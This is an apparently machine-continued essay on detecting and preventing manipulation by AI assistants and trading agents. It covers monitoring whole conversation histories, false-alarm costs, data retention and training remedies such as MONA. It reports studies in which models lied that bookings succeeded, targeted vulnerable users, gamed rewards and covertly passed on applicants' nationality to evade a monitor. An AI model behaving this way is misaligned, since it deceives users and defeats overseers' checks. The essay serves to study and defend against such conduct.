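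However, the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the descriptions informative and checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity. An overseer could reasonably use the descriptions to decide what to test. If the descriptions kept mentioning the option before purchases, the next step would be to remove the option and run the agent again.

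Simpler agents write nothing, but their workings may be easier to inspect. Ashton argues that courts have an advantage with algorithms because they cannot inspect a human defendant's mind. If an agent keeps a table of expected payoffs, an overseer can read the whole table. The table may show only that buying late has a high expected payoff, without predicting the closing price. Ashton's requirement that an agent foresee the result is difficult to apply to such a system, although Ashton suggests that its payoff estimates amount to implicit plans.

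### Influence that ignores reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* avoids the question of intent by arguing that manipulation is careless influence. On this account, a manipulator influences people without caring whether the influence reveals good reasons to them. For example, a person might share fake news to show which group she belongs to. She may not want anyone to believe something false, but she did not choose the story because it was informative.

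Klenk has since replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the earlier word suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. An influential rival account, described in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, treats manipulation as trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms for belief, desire or emotion. This account is hard to apply to software that has no view about such norms. For Klenk, the influence only has to be non-accidental, and *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* extends this to recommender systems and generative AI by looking at what the system optimizes for.

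An overseer could test for indifference by changing the client's circumstances as well as the commission. For example, the fund company could run 100 conversations for each combination and count those in which the assistant favors the expensive fund.

| | The expensive fund suits the client | The cheap fund suits the client |
|---|---|---|
| Company earns more from the expensive fund | 80 | 76 |
| Company earns more from the cheap fund | 22 | 20 |

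This assistant's recommendations change with the commission and hardly at all with the client's needs, so it does badly under both kinds of account. Suppose another assistant favors the expensive fund about 80 times out of 100 in every cell, perhaps because it learned from the company's marketing material. Changing the commission has no effect, so the experiment provides no evidence that this assistant aims at commission. But its advice is just as unresponsive to the client's needs, so the overseer can still condemn it under Klenk's account.

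That is an advantage, since a client who receives bad advice has little reason to care whether a commission explains it. But the account may be too broad. An assistant trained on sales might give excellent advice because satisfied clients buy more. If indifference depends on what the system optimizes for, this assistant is still indifferent to the client's reasons, even though its advice follows them closely. The table avoids this problem by testing the advice itself, but someone must then decide which fund suits which client, and advisers disagree about that.

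The account also doesn't work well for markets. Traders, such as a pension fund buying shares, aren't trying to give each other reasons for anything, so if indifference were enough, every trade that moved a price would be manipulation. Advice is different because clients rely on it to reflect their needs. An overseer could therefore look for purpose when judging trades and for indifference when judging advice.

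Carroll and colleagues mention a position between the two, from the philosopher Marcia Baron, that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. This fits the fund company better than the assistant. The company intended to sell its fund, and if it ignored an obvious risk that the assistant was using clients' distress to sell it, the company could be the manipulator even if nobody there planned any of the replies.

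## What does reviewing whole sequences catch, and what does it cost?

An overseer can test a system's purpose before release or after a complaint, but can't rerun every conversation and trading day with a different commission or option. While the system is in use, the overseer has to decide what to check and how much of the record to keep. Reviewing whole sequences can catch harms that build up over many steps, if someone has worked out what to count or look for. It also produces false alarms and late warnings, and usually requires storing more of what people said and did.

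### What the overseer has to store

The simplest form of trajectory-level review is a running total with a cap. The investment firm could limit its agent's purchases in the last half hour to 1 percent of an average day's volume. On such a day, fifteen of the agent's sixty orders would use up the limit, and the firm's software would block the sixteenth. The software would only have to store the total so far.

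A running record can also hold a few facts instead of a total. The monitor in *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these three values to look up how often similar tasks went wrong within the next few steps. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step on its own caught 20 violations and wrongly flagged 13 safe runs. When the model could also see the three most recent actions, it caught 22 violations but wrongly flagged 16 safe runs.

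The tasks made violations easy to detect, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that a compact record works better than giving a judge more to read. Of the 357 runs, every communication run ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs but only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at any actions, would have caught 97 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the safe runs, compared with 95 and 12 percent for the monitor.

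Pattern rules specify which actions may follow which. In an example from *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent her money last week. The agent must first list her transactions, and may then send money only to a person and in an amount that appear on the list. The software has to store how far the agent has got through the pattern and any earlier results the rule refers to. A pattern can also have a time limit. One rule in *MI9* (2025) requires a manager to approve an action within 60 seconds.

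These rules depend on accurate records. If a rule requires a manager's approval before an agent deletes a file, the record must show which file was approved and that the approval came from the manager. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats reliable information about where data came from as a prerequisite for any rule that depends on history.

An overseer can also add up weak evidence in a running score, or have a person or a language model read the history.

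| Form of review | What it stores | What it could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Running total with a cap | The total so far | The trading agent has bought more than 1 percent of daily volume near the close |
| Pattern rule | Progress through the pattern, and the earlier results it refers to | The agent buys near the close on the day the firm's option expires |
| Accumulated evidence | A running score, plus labeled past cases for setting the alarm | The investment assistant mentions market falls more often than an honest one would |
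| Reading the history | The full text or summaries of it | Falls came up in eight of the client's sessions and fees in only one |

### Seventeen weak clues

Suppose a steering assistant would write a certain kind of reply 1.2 times as often as an honest assistant would. One such reply is very weak evidence of steering. But if the overseer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 for each such reply, the score is about 18 after sixteen replies and about 22 after seventeen.

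*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar score to catch AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 20, an honest series has at most a 5 percent chance of ever setting it off, however long it runs. The reason is the same as in gambling. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets still has $1 on average at any later point, so she can't reach $20 more than one time in twenty. In the example, seventeen replies together pass the alarm level, though none comes near it alone.

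The multiplication assumes that the replies are independent pieces of evidence, but replies to the same client rarely are. If she is worried about market falls and keeps asking about them, an honest assistant will keep mentioning them too, so the overseer learns little new from the eighth mention. If only eight of the seventeen replies added new evidence, the score would be about 4. Sadhuka and colleagues acknowledge that scores within a series generally depend on each other, so they use past cases to estimate how likely the whole series so far is under each explanation. Somebody has to label those cases first, which would be difficult for steering, since the *DISARM* researchers agreed only moderately on which replies were manipulative.

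Seventeen suggestive replies in a row would also be unusual. Suppose the steering assistant mentions market falls in 60 percent of its replies and an honest one does so in 50 percent. Each mention multiplies the score by 60/50, or 1.2, and each reply without a mention multiplies it by 40/50, or 0.8. The steering assistant's score grows by about 2 percent per reply on average, so it takes roughly 150 replies to reach 20. At four replies a session, that is about 37 sessions, but the client moved her savings after 12.

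The overseer can get an answer sooner by pooling replies from many clients. If the fund company has 1,000 clients, one session each provides 4,000 replies, which is plenty to distinguish 60 percent from 50. The pooled replies can show that the assistant is slanted, but not that it changed any particular client's mind.

Accumulating evidence does not always work better than a simpler rule. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared Sadhuka and colleagues' method with a rule that raises an alarm the first time a single score crosses a fixed threshold. The simple rule was competitive at catching wrong answers and harmful replies, and it raised alarms earlier. However, each score came from a model that had read everything up to that point, so the simple rule used the history too. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The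 monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs with a scoring model trained for the task, but less than 80 percent with a general-purpose one.

### Ninety real alerts among ten thousand

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are manipulative, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes almost 1,700 hours.

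The overseer can reduce false alerts by raising the alarm threshold, but the alarms then come later. To limit false alerts to about 100 per million conversations, the running score would have to reach 10,000 instead of 20 before triggering an alarm. If each reply multiplies the score by 1.2, reaching 10,000 takes 51 replies, while reaching 20 takes 17.

A stricter limit on false alarms also requires more past conversations. Sadhuka and colleagues give a procedure for choosing the alarm level from labeled conversations. To be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of honest conversations will set off the alarm, an overseer needs at least 59 honest past conversations. To be equally confident of a 0.01 percent limit, the overseer needs almost 30,000.

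A second check can reduce the alerts to a number that a small team could read. If it keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and only 1 percent of the false ones, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones remain. This only works if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Two copies of the same language model would probably flag the same harmless conversations.

The harm a false alert does depends on what it triggers. If a compliance officer reads a conversation and finds nothing, the officer has lost ten minutes, but if the monitor halts an agent halfway through a task, somebody may have to repair the unfinished work. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tests a monitor that can score a trajectory in progress, and concludes that detecting harmful behavior is easier than letting an agent continue when it was about to do the right thing. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification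 in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a milder response. Its monitor follows the conversation and can send the assistant advice before it replies, but by default sends none, because aggressive intervention makes assistants refuse harmless requests.

### Trading agents with honest jobs

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how much controls hinder a trader with a legitimate task. They ran 1,680 sessions in a simulated market, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In some sessions the model had to buy 40 lots (standard trading quantities) as cheaply as possible, and in others it acted as a dealer. Each session lasted twelve simulated minutes, and the model made a decision every minute.

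The researchers tested two kinds of gate, which check an order before it reaches the market. A per-order gate checks the size of each order separately, so it might reject an order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. An aggregate gate also adds up the model's waiting orders on each side of the market. It rejects a new order that would push that side's total above twice the quantity other traders typically post at the best price. The researchers then applied surveillance rules to the record of each session. One rule flags large orders that a trader cancels within 180 seconds of posting them, after trading on the other side of the market.

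That rule never raised an alert. Every alert in the experiment was a self-match, in which a model's new order traded against one of its own waiting orders. Self-matches can create a false impression of activity, though the surveillance rules do not estimate intent. All of them happened while the models were acting as dealers. Without a gate, Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku self-matched in 3 of 240.

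Both gates reject orders that would cause a self-match, so alerts fell to zero whenever either gate was on. An absence of alerts therefore does not show that an agent follows the rules.

With the aggregate gate on, Sonnet's two-sided fills fell by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15 percent. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the amounts a dealer buys and sells, so they show how much of its job the dealer completed. The aggregate cap accounted for only 9 of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders. Another 63 broke a limit on how many different prices a trader could quote at once, and 16 would have caused self-matches. Haiku's results also suggest that the cap does little to reduce dealers' fills. Without the reminder, its two-sided fills averaged 13.1 lots under the per-order gate and 14.0 under the aggregate one. On the buying task, however, the cap reduced the share of the order that Haiku completed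 by about 5 percentage points.

The conduct reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku rarely self-matched even without the reminder, and with it lost 2.8 lots of two-sided fills for no detectable benefit. A firm can't assume that a control tested on one model will reduce trading by the same amount on another.

Nandi and colleagues also trained a detector on features of whole sessions, such as the share of orders that the trader canceled. It wrongly flagged only 3 percent of legitimate sessions overall, but all of these errors involved one large dealer that often replaced its quotes. The detector flagged 15 of that dealer's 100 sessions and none of the 400 sessions by four other legitimate traders.

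The experiment is less informative about the invented trading agent, which buys shares and keeps them, because the aggregate gate counts only waiting orders and drops each purchase once it is complete. A firm worried about the closing price would need to count the shares its agent had bought, and would still have to set a cap without knowing how many honest purchases the cap would block.

### Testing histories, not just final answers

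Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use. They think this happens because safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents, which are easier to see. They object to inferring that a system is safe for months of use because nobody found a bad reply in a sample. Stewart's non-closure argument also counts against this inference. Li, Jiang and Liu support their view with argument rather than an experiment, and they do not claim that repeated use is generally harmful.

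Li and colleagues point out that a test with many turns of conversation still doesn't assess the trajectory if the evaluator labels only the final answer. In the client's last session, the assistant might just explain how to transfer her savings, and that answer would pass whatever had happened in the previous eleven sessions.

They suggest varying the history instead. The fund company could have a simulated client mention the market fall once or several times, ask about fees before or after it, take a break between sessions, disagree with the assistant, or talk to it with its memory turned off. The evaluator would see whether the assistant keeps pushing in the same direction. Combining these five variations in every way gives 32 histories. Running each one 20 times produces 640 conversations of twelve sessions each, which software can handle but is far too many for people to read closely.

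Li and colleagues accept that such testing is expensive and could delay useful products. They would base the amount required on the role a company offers its product for, so a tool for one isolated task would need less than a personal adviser. That seems sensible, though companies often sell a general assistant without deciding which of the two it is.

### Summaries of summaries

Once people are using a system, they soon produce more conversations than anyone can read. Anthropic faced this problem after October 2024, when it let Claude operate computers by clicking and typing. A single request to click a button looks the same whether the user is testing a website or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

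*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's response. A language model first summarizes each interaction in about a paragraph. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It cites particular interactions so that a human can check its conclusions before Anthropic warns or bans anyone. The model also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not listed them. A running total or a pattern rule could not have flagged these, because someone has to specify in advance what to count or match.

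Anthropic's staff compared individual summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98 percent complete enough. At that rate, a report based on 200 summaries would include about eight that weren't accurate enough. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall patterns highly reliable in practice, but acknowledge that the quality of these reports is harder to measure.

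These summaries were designed to catch users who misuse Claude. Steering by an assistant would be easier to miss, because a summary might record that the client asked about her fund's fall and received a correct explanation. Twelve such summaries would look harmless. The slant would show only if the summaries also recorded which topics the assistant raised unprompted and what it left out.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short stored notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use to adjust its responses in later conversations if someone may be at risk of suicide or violence. In difficult test cases that spanned several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is hard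 to judge how many responses were still unsafe. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

These notes resemble the note the investment assistant saved about the client's distress, but OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

### Who keeps the records

Most trajectory-level review requires storing replies, whereas action-level review can examine a reply and delete it immediately. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and replies for at least 30 days, even for business customers who were used to having nothing stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analyzing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews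 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and thought it could hurt its business.

Many customers in regulated industries objected. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts while automated systems search a rolling window of them. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that this system was in public beta by late November. OpenAI is developing a similar system. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, its existing safety checks for customers who don't allow storage look at each interaction individually, while the new system looks for patterns across related interactions without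 showing employees the content.

The compromise works well for stolen passwords and cyberattacks, because the customer wants to know about them. It would work less well for steering. If the fund company holds the records and receives the alerts, the only party that learns about a slanted assistant is the one that profits from it. (Neither company says its system looks for steering.)

The length of the window also limits what a review can catch. If the client talks to her assistant once a week, her twelve sessions take eleven weeks, and a 30-day window never contains more than five of them. The company could keep the full text for longer, or keep only a count of how often the assistant had raised market falls and fees, which would reveal much less about her. Li and colleagues warn that trajectory safety must not justify "unlimited surveillance," and recommend collecting as little data as possible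 and keeping it for a limited time.

### What single checks do better

Some harms happen in one step. *Agent Safety From Within* describes a patient who asks an agent to optimize the settings of an implant in their nervous system. The system reports headaches and muscle twitching, and the agent changes the strength, length and frequency of the electrical pulses without asking anyone. Requiring agents to get a clinician's approval before changing these settings would stop the change before it reached the patient, while reading the whole history afterwards would only explain what had gone wrong.

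A rule about single actions is also easier to follow and to dispute. If a gate rejects an order for exceeding 20 lots, the trader knows why and can send a smaller one. But when a reviewer decides that twelve sessions were one-sided, nobody can say which sentence the assistant should have changed. Li and colleagues want users to be able to report a harmful sequence without identifying one offending sentence. That would be fair to users, but it would give the developer less information about what to fix.

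Reviewing a sequence isn't necessarily slower than reviewing single actions. The slow part is having a model read text, whether it reads one action or a hundred. A limit on order size takes almost no time to check, and so does a running total, which needs only one addition. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor took less than a thousandth of a millisecond to look up its answer, while the language model that judged single steps took 588 milliseconds.

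A running total or pattern rule can also stop an action before it happens, as the cap on the trading agent's purchases does. Developers therefore have to choose between prevention and trajectory-level review mainly when harm becomes visible only after many steps, as it does in conversations.

### Dividing the work

Reviewing actions one at a time suits those that can do serious damage by themselves, especially irreversible ones, such as sending a confidential file or making a payment. It is also enough for isolated tasks with no memory, like Stewart's spam filter. Running totals suit harms an overseer can measure in advance, such as spending or trading volume. Pattern rules suit duties that depend on an earlier event, such as an approval. Advice and companionship require a person or model to review histories, because no single number can show whether a client has heard both sides.

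The firm can check every order from the trading agent against an order-size limit and a cap on purchases near the close, with a lower cap on days when the firm holds an option on the stock. Neither check requires anyone to read anything, so a compliance officer could spend time on the few days when the agent reached the cap.

For the investment assistant, a check on each reply can catch false statements and make sure that any reply recommending a fund also gives its fee. The slant across replies is harder to catch, but the company could look for it without continuously watching every conversation. It could test the assistant on varied histories before release, then review a client's full history only when she asks to move her savings, before the money moves. If 30 of 100 clients ask to switch in a year, the company would review 30 histories instead of thousands of individual replies. Clients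 would have to agree to let the company keep their conversations until then, and the reviewer's pay should not depend on sales of the expensive fund.

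## Can training remove the incentive to steer?

Reviewers look for steering an assistant may already have learned. A developer could instead try to train an assistant that gains nothing by steering. Researchers have tested several ways to do this in small simulations, with some success. Each requires a person to get something right, such as a forecast or a baseline, and none removes incentives that arise after training.

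### How a reward teaches steering

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with later rewards as well as the immediate one. At step i, ordinary training favors the action with the highest value of

rᵢ + expected total of all later rewards,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward. If the later rewards depend on how a person reacts, an action can earn them by changing the person. The formula treats a client who switches funds because the new one suits her exactly like a client who switches because the assistant has frightened her.

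Suppose the fund company rewards its assistant with the client's rating of a reply, from 0 to 1, plus 1 if she later moves her savings into the company's fund. In session two, she asks about inflation. A plain answer gets an average rating of 0.70, and 10 percent of clients who receive it later switch, so the average reward is 0.80. An answer that also reminds her of the fall in the spring gets an average rating of 0.65, but 30 percent later switch, so the average reward is 0.95. Training therefore favors the reminder, even though clients like it less. Trading agents trained on profit learn to push prices for the same reason.

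### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes how Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please simulated users. Language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model to write more like the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and less like the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

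The model behaved well almost all the time at first, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It learned to encourage users who described an urge to gamble or drink, because these users rewarded encouragement. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. With these users, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. This case is the most similar to the investment assistant, because the model earned better ratings later by changing what the user did.

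In the conversations about urges, the researchers also tried making 98 percent of users reward good advice. The model learned to identify the other 2 percent from notes about their character and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. An auditor who read 50 of these conversations at random would have had a 36 percent chance of reading none with a vulnerable user.

The model could learn to target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't mention vulnerability. In one version, the notes showed that vulnerable users preferred red and other users preferred blue, and the model learned to use that difference. In another, the two groups began identically, so the model could only tell them apart by talking to them. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

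Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, which did little even when the examples made up 75 percent of it. The examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. The researchers also had another language model act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them, which was harder to detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The judge often missed this tactic, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors.

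These conversations contained only one or two replies from the model. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The study is therefore good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to target vulnerable users, but weak evidence that it would teach a model to slant its replies across twelve sessions.

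A later study at Meta used real people and found something milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a chatbot partly on a prediction of which replies would receive a heart emoji, then tested each version on at least a million live prompts. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of replies, up from 0.72 percent, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The extra goodbyes are easy to notice, and this is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't want, rather than evidence of manipulation.

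*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a commercial chatbot, reports a related problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users often rated the final answer but not an early clarifying question, so models that predicted their feedback came to favor long answers over questions. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate replies. A fund company would have good reason to do the same, since an assistant that never asks when the client will need her money can't advise her well.

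Training on longer conversations doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model was trained on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. It raised its score with some of the tricks it had used when trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once.

### Rewarding a forecast

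Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, stops later rewards from counting at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to favor the action with the highest value of

rᵢ + approvalᵢ,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the forecast.

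For the investment assistant, the overseer could be a human adviser whose pay doesn't depend on sales. The two replies to the inflation question would then score as follows.

| What training counts | Plain answer | Answer with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and later switch (ordinary training) | 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.95 |
| Rating only | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Rating and approval, if the adviser thinks the reminder is slanted | 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90 | 0.65 + 0.10 = 0.75 |
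| Rating and approval, if the adviser thinks the reminder is prudent | 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90 | 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.95 |

Training only on the rating also removes the incentive to frighten her, but models trained this way tend to neglect the conversation as a whole. Approval is supposed to make up for this neglect.

In the last row, the incentive to remind her returns. The adviser could easily make this mistake, because any single reminder about risk may well be prudent. If the adviser slightly overrated every reminder, training would produce one in every session, and the slant would build up as before, even if the assistant had no plan. An adviser who had read the earlier sessions could mark down the eighth reminder, so approval requires the history just as much as review does.

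Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote invented loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. But the researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, so the model could get more reward by secretly passing it on in the rewritten text.

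Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through emphasis. In one comparison, only the applicant's nationality differed. The summary for the Welsh version mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the English one included a warning that she had very little disposable income. The monitor found almost nothing to penalize. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

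The shading returned when the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed model then made. This matters for the fund company, which might be tempted to approve replies based on whether clients later seemed happy, even though many frightened clients would be happy with their new fund.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. A client choosing between two funds probably doesn't need advice of that kind. And when the reward is faulty, MONA can improve real performance. In another of the three settings, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, while the model trained with MONA received less reward but did better on independent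 tests.

Nobody can approve millions of replies, so a company would probably have to train software to do it. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the remaining setting, a simple game in which an agent can block a camera and score twice.

| Training | Cheated | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect approver | 0% | 99.9% |
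| MONA with a learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original experiment's published data. Heath's 0 percent result is less encouraging than it looks, because the agent usually failed and so had little opportunity to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original's, so they can't show whether longer training would bring back the cheating or fix the failures.

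MONA also does nothing about harm that takes only one reply. In two of Williams and colleagues' four types of conversation, including the one about gambling and drinking, the model replied only once, so there were no later rewards to remove. Almost two years ago, in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

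### Leaving out gains that pass through fear

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let later rewards count but leave out any gain that comes from changing the person. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Their examples include political beliefs and the market price of an asset. Let U be the total reward and Z(a) the delicate part as it develops after action a. Ordinary training scores the action by

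U(a, Z(a)),

while a path-specific objective scores it by

U(a, Z(d)),

where d is a default action. The agent still gets credit for what it does, but only as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after the default.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long route for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a shorter route for a reward of 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, pushing earns nothing, because the score is calculated as if the person were still blocking the path. The agent therefore takes the long route, though it will use the shorter one if the person falls in by accident.

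In the client's case, the company could treat her fear of market falls as delicate and the plain answer as the default. Suppose 12 percent of clients would switch after a reminder that left their fear unchanged, because it told a few of them something useful. The reminder would then score 0.65 + 0.12 = 0.77, less than the plain answer's 0.80. In the trading agent's case, the firm could calculate the option's payout from what the price would have been without the agent's orders, as in the test for intent. The purchases would then cost $12,500 and earn nothing, so the agent would learn not to make them.

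Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems, whose users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The path-specific versions changed users' preferences more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and took less than 15 percent longer to train. Preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random, so removing the incentive to steer users doesn't remove all influence on them.

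The method also depends on a correct causal diagram. Suppose the reminder makes the client ask more questions about falls, and the answers persuade her to switch. If the company marks only her fear as delicate, the assistant still gets credit for gains that pass through her questions. But if it marks everything she thinks and asks as delicate, the assistant gets no credit even for teaching her how fees work.

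Even with the right diagram, the company would struggle to measure what the method requires. It can't observe her fear directly, and it would have to estimate what would have happened over many sessions if her fear had developed differently. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments generally can't establish this beyond a single step, so a developer needs further assumptions or simulated users, and simulated users are an unreliable guide to how much real people change.

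### Penalizing the change itself

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compare the user with what she would otherwise have been like. They score each recommendation three times and add the results:

score = value to her now + value to her at the start + value to her under a baseline.

The baseline is the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. A system that reshapes her tastes can raise the first number, but it will usually lower the other two.

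They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were easier to satisfy in some regions than in others.

| Average score by | Long-term training | Short-term training | Long-term training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Baseline preferences | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

Ordinary long-term training pushed users toward one region, where they received items that their earlier selves would not have valued. Short-term training alone reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines.

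The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement (the first row) fell by 30 percent, and few companies would consider that a slight loss. The total of the three scores rose from about 6 to 16, but the penalized system was trained to maximize that total, so the increase is less impressive than it looks.

A real company would have to estimate these preferences from behavior. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used a learned model of users to train and score an unpenalized system. Its estimated total was 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The penalized system still scored higher under the learned model, so such a model may be good enough for choosing between systems but not for certifying that one is safe.

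The choice of baseline can reverse the result, as it can in an effect test. Suppose the fund company gives each of two possible outcomes for the client a score out of 10.

| Judged by | Assistant frightens her and she switches | Assistant doesn't, and she stays |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences now | 9 | 8 |
| Her preferences at the start | 3 | 8 |
| Baseline of neutral information | 4 | 7 |
| Baseline of alarming news every day | 9 | 3 |

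If only her current preferences count, frightening her scores higher, by 9 to 8. With all three scores and the neutral baseline, it scores lower, by 16 to 23. But with the alarming baseline it scores higher again, by 21 to 19, because the news would have frightened her anyway. The penalty also counts against an honest adviser who talks a client out of a bad investment, because the client originally wanted it.

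*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting change instead of penalizing it. A system may shift a person's preferences only so far in one step, and only so far in total, compared with a reference system. The limit on the total matters in the client's case, because a cap of half a point per session on a 10-point scale of fear would still allow a rise of 6 points over twelve sessions. But somebody must still choose the reference system, and the paper says that the right one depends on cultural and developmental context. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each could either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. A developer will probably not find a reference system that everyone accepts.

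### Incentives that training did not create

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, the company could bring the incentive back with a sentence in the assistant's instructions. Yue and colleagues added goals to the instructions, such as steering the user toward an option or increasing the user's dependence. These goals significantly changed the mix of manipulation strategies that DeepSeek-V3.2 used, but had almost no effect on GPT-5.4. An overseer therefore can't assume that instructions that were harmless with one model will be harmless with another.

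Incentives can also come from the task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that telling models about an incentive had little effect when they were sorting an inbox. Incentives built into the rules of a bargaining task and a committee task had effects two to three times as large. This fits the earlier experiment with shopping assistants, where merely mentioning that the platform would benefit changed no choices. The fund company should worry less about a line saying that it earns more from its own fund than about a setup that gives the assistant more time with clients who seem likely to buy.

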